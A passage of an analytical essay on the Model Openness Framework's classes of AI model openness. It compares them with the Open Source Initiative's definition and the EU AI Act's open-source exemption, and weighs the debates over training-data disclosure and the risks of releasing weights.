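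The classes match researchers' needs rather better. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) worked out which conclusions scientists can safely draw from different kinds of model. The company behind a closed model can change it without notice, withdraw it, or add hidden instructions and filters, so researchers may not know what they have tested. With downloadable weights, they can fix the version and run the model without such additions. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models.

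Class III therefore suits that work, but so does a Llama model without a class. White and colleagues' best reply is that science also depends on repetition. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep a copy of the model, which they can share if the licence allows it, and Class III guarantees that permission.

Open weights are not always enough for research into why a model behaves as it does. To trace a behaviour to the training data, researchers often need the data and checkpoints from different stages of training. Class I requires both, which is good evidence that its set of components is useful. Some studies need more, such as several training runs from different random starting points, which no class requires.

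Under the framework's rules, a model could also reach Class III, the lowest class, without everything a user needs to run it. White and colleagues put inference code, which runs the model, in Class II and list tokenizers, which convert text into the units the model processes, among the Class II supporting tools. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight only if the producer supplies both. Producers usually do.

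## The framework in definitions, law and the debate over releasing weights

In 2024, while White and colleagues were still revising their paper, the Open Source Initiative was writing its Open Source AI Definition through public drafts. It wanted a pass-or-fail test of whether people are free to use, study, modify and share an AI system. To apply the test, reviewers needed a list of the parts a producer had to release, and the Model Openness Framework contained such a list.

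### How the Initiative borrowed the component list

When the Initiative announced draft version 0.0.7 on its forum, it said it had separated the checklist from the rest of the definition and based the checklist on the framework. It had not yet decided what legal terms a model's weights should carry. One lawyer replied that copyright probably cannot protect weights, because they are produced by mathematical calculations. On that view, a producer would need a contract to enforce even a demand for credit, and White and colleagues' advice on which licence suits weights would matter less than they suppose.

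Amanda Casari, who led work on open source and AI at Google's open-source office and had reviewed the draft, objected to borrowing from the framework in *Concerns and feedback on anchoring on the Model Openness Framework*. She argued that the framework's grouping of code, data and documents is not neutral, and that its creators hold a particular view of which intellectual property law applies to each component. She also complained that it does not match how developers release models, so they could not adopt it. She contrasted it with a 2018 proposal for documenting datasets, whose creators had spent years revising it with the people who would have to follow it.

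A participant from Japan replied that the Initiative had borrowed only the classification of components from White and colleagues. It took its legal requirements from its own long-standing definition of open source.

That addresses the complaint about intellectual property but not the others, because the Initiative had borrowed the grouping of components. Casari also seems to have been largely right about usability, since White admitted later that year that the framework's complexity had held back its adoption.

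The discussion did produce a compromise. One participant suggested moving the checklist into a separate document, so that the Open Source Initiative could update it often without changing the definition. The Initiative now describes the checklist as "a learning tool" and warns that it is "not an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI". It also acknowledges that the list is closely tied to generative AI and may not suit other kinds of machine learning.

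### Meeting the definition without earning a class

The final checklist still uses the framework's components but sorts them differently:

| Component | Initiative's checklist | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final weights | Required | Class III |
| Training, validation and testing code | Required | Class II |
| Inference code | Required | Class II |
| Supporting libraries and tools | Required | Class II |
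| Data preprocessing code | Required | Class I |
| Datasets | Enough to meet the data requirement; otherwise the documents must meet it | Class I |
| Data card and technical report | Count towards the data requirement | Class III |
| Research paper | Counts towards the data requirement | Class I |
| Evaluation code and evaluation data | Optional | Class II |
| Evaluation results and model card | Optional | Class III |

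No point on the framework's range of classes matches the Initiative's definition, so the Initiative's suggestion to picture its requirements as a bar across that range is misleading. Suppose the laboratory behind Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, publishes the weights, all the code and a thorough account of its data, but no model card or test results. Heron could meet the definition but would not qualify for any class. If the laboratory instead publishes only what Class III requires, Heron qualifies for that class but fails the definition because its training code is missing.

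A Class II model can fail as well, since the framework requires preprocessing code only at Class I. DeepSeek-R1 has an MIT licence and reportedly reached Class III, but participants in the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* agreed that it is not open source AI because its training data and crucial parts of its training process remain closed.

The schemes differ because they have different purposes. The Initiative's definition covers what people need to change a system, which doesn't include published benchmark scores. White and colleagues also want users to be able to check a producer's claims, so they ask for benchmark results even in the lowest class.

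### Must open source AI include its training data?

The Initiative's most disputed decision was to ask for information about the training data rather than the data itself. The final definition requires enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

In October 2024, a developer at Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, argued against this in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*. If an ordinary open-source program started inserting advertisements into its output, any programmer could delete the code responsible and rebuild the program. If an AI model whose data is secret did the same, the developer argued, only the original producer could find the cause and train a clean version. Outsiders can build on such a model, which the developer calls "ToxicCandy", but they cannot improve the process that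 made it, and this protects the producer's monopoly.

A critic of version 0.0.7 had made the same point by comparing training data to source code and weights to a compiled program. In this comparison, weights released without data are like freeware, which people may run but cannot properly change.

The advertising example is somewhat overstated. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop advertising, and people have adapted many models without seeing the original data. But without that data, they can't trace the behaviour to its source, or be confident that fine-tuning has removed it and not just made it rarer. The argument is therefore stronger for the freedom to study a model than for the freedom to modify it.

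Defenders of the Initiative's position replied that no model would meet a definition that required data. They pointed to Pythia, a very open family of language models whose developers could not distribute the training data because of legal uncertainty. A data requirement would also permanently exclude models trained by federated learning, in which the data stays where it was collected, for example in separate hospitals, and never reaches the developer.

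The claim that "no model" could meet a data requirement was wrong. Another participant pointed to StarCoder2, a model for writing code whose developers distribute their dataset, and a laboratory could also train a model on Wikipedia alone. But the weaker claim, that a data requirement would exclude most useful models, is hard to dispute. The requirement could also favor reckless developers. If two laboratories train on the same copyrighted photographs and only one is willing to risk a lawsuit by publishing them, only that laboratory's model would count as open source. The hospital case is the best argument for the Initiative's position, because the developer there has a good reason to withhold the data that is unrelated to protecting a business.

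White and colleagues avoid the dispute by grading openness. They require datasets only for Class I, under any licence or none, so a producer can keep its data secret and still reach Class II. The definition requires a fuller account of the data than Class III, where a vague data card may pass, but unlike Class I it does not require the data itself. Pythia's developers would have faced the same legal problem if they had tried to reach Class I, because the framework's dataset exception does not make it lawful to publish other people's text.

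Grading is useful here because a researcher who needs the data and a company that does not can look for different classes without first agreeing on what "open source" means.

### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The term also has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Many of the small models on Hugging Face fall below that compute threshold.

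Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53(2) lifts both documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative.

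The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Lawmakers wrote in *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or show that the provider respected copyright. The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

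In *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets the exemption. The provider must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other systems.

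The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. Access rules must not unfairly discriminate by country of origin, which may rule out the versions of Llama whose licence withholds rights from people in the EU.

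The Commission also rules out most ways of making money from access to the model. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, makes users buy support, or offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. It may still sell optional services. Under *Recital 103*, putting a model on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

The Commission is more lenient about restrictions than White and colleagues. Providers may add "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. This is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, which allows no restrictions on use beyond requiring credit and sharing on similar terms. If the lenient paragraph prevails, a model with an OpenRAIL licence, such as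 BLOOM, might qualify for the exemption, though the licence disqualifies it from every class in the framework.

The conditions and remaining duties compare with Class III as follows:

| Matter | EU exemption | Class III |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Public information about it | Code under an OSI-approved licence |
| Weights | Public, under a free and open-source licence | Public, under an open licence, with the optimizer state if there is one |
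| Guidance on use | Set minimum content | Model card required, content only recommended |
| Technical report | Not a condition | Required |
| Evaluation results | Not a condition | Required |
| Training data | Public summary on an official template (a remaining duty) | Data card |
| Copyright policy | Required (a remaining duty) | Not required |
| Restrictions on use | Some safety terms allowed | None allowed |
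| Making money from access | Mostly ruled out | No separate rule |
| Most capable models | Excluded | Same rules as for any model |

Most Class III models below the systemic-risk threshold would probably qualify for the exemption, but a producer cannot use the badge as proof. A model card that satisfies the framework may describe the model's limitations in too little detail for the Commission. A provider can also qualify for the exemption without publishing any test results, but its model would then have no class under the framework.

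inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the Act's approach to open source as minimalist, because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor the practical possibility of replicating the model. The same is true of Class III. The exemption also gives companies a new reason for open-washing, since a model that passes as open source costs less to document.

The law has a better deterrent than the framework, which appeals to reputation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, examine their models, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company that wrongly claims the exemption and skips the documentation therefore risks a fine. Fines may be rare at first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations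 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office plans to use its formal powers when discussions with a company are not enough. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The exemption did not change in 2026, when the EU passed the Digital Omnibus. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the Omnibus as the first major revision of how the Act is put into practice. It delays some requirements and simplifies others for smaller organisations. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and flags Omnibus amendments, shows no changes to that article. The guidelines are less secure because they are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

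No law or regulator seems to use the Model Openness Framework. The Commission's conditions for the exemption do not refer to it, and a model's class has no legal effect in the EU. The nearest thing to official recognition is a recommendation in a United Nations University report. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the framework as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems that seek certification as "digital public goods". These are open technologies that serve the UN's development goals. No AI system had obtained that certification when the report was published. The report also recommends a separate annex on public value and risk, with a few mandatory indicators, to provide information that the framework's classes could not.

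### What a class cannot settle about releasing weights

White and colleagues leave safety out of the framework's scope, and its documentation requirements do little to address it. A producer must publish evaluation results but may choose what to test, so it can report only accuracy and speed. The framework recommends, but does not require, that the model card cover risks and how the producer has reduced them. A model that readily helps with cyberattacks could therefore earn Class III, whether or not its producer had tested for this and published the results.

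This matters more for downloadable weights than for ordinary software, because a producer cannot take them back. If Heron's laboratory finds a dangerous ability a month after release, it can delete the files from its own page, but not from other people's computers. White and colleagues list the inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of open models, and add that each property brings benefits as well as risks. Because the producer cannot withdraw the model, a scientist can repeat an experiment years later, but a criminal can also keep using it.

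The usual arguments for openness are audit, research and competition. Outsiders can look for faults that a company has missed or may not want to disclose. Researchers can study a fixed version of a model, and small firms or speakers of neglected languages can adapt it without asking permission. White and colleagues also cite a review that found that the benefits of open models outweigh their drawbacks, but they wrote in 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

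The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (15 September 2026) mainly emphasises competition. The Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, in supporting calls for the United States to develop more open models, on the grounds that they give users local control and lower costs. The two organisations describe the benefits of open-weight models as well as open source AI. So the Initiative is willing to support models that don't meet its strict definition of open source when the alternative is a closed model.

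The case for restricting the release of weights starts from misuse, such as the disinformation, illegal content and security vulnerabilities that White and colleagues mention. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. People who download the weights can run the model without these controls and fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. An open licence explicitly allows them to modify the model. A restrictive licence might deter a company from misusing the model, but it would probably not deter a criminal.

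Officials at the Asian Development Bank, which funded Stinckwich and colleagues' study, raise this worry in their 2026 foreword to it. They write that "requiring full openness of these components may introduce risks of misuse", referring to training data, weights and code. The study recommends a framework whose highest class, Class I, requires releasing all three. The two positions are compatible if certifiers use the classes to describe a release and don't insist on Class I, but the foreword shows that even people who want AI to be a public good may not want everything published.

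The Next Web reported in July 2026 that open weights also make the AI Act harder for regulators to enforce. It mentioned Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that developers had ranked above leading American models on a blind coding test. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market. A recall could end access to a hosted model within hours, but for a downloadable model it would mostly stop new downloads from official sources. In the same article, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, urged companies to take "preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred". He was speaking of AI companies in general, but his advice applies especially to a release that nobody can correct afterwards.

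Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026) takes a middle position. Its framework grew out of a 2024 meeting that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics for more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. Like White and colleagues, its creators divide an AI system into components such as data, code and weights, but they treat openness as a gradient and decline to name one correct level for every system. They also argue that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the risk depends on the safeguards, moderation and governance around it.

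That is a sensible reason not to read a class as a safety rating, but it is less reassuring as an argument for releasing weights. A company that hosts a model chooses the safeguards, but once the weights are public, every user chooses their own. Anyone assessing an open release therefore has to consider people who will run the model without safeguards.

None of these 2026 statements measures how much harm open models cause, or how much they add to what people could already do with other tools. That depends on the model and on what is already available, and the framework's classes don't record either.

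Once a producer has published a model's weights, moving up the classes will often allow much more scrutiny while adding comparatively little danger. Most of the potential for misuse comes with the weights, which even Class III requires. Much of what auditors need comes only with the code and test data of Class II and the datasets of Class I. Some datasets, however, are hazardous in themselves.

But the framework does not help a producer decide whether to release a model's weights. A laboratory could withhold them for safety reasons and publish its data, code, test results and research paper under open licences. Outsiders could then learn far more about its model than about most open-weight models, but it would still not qualify for any of the framework's classes.
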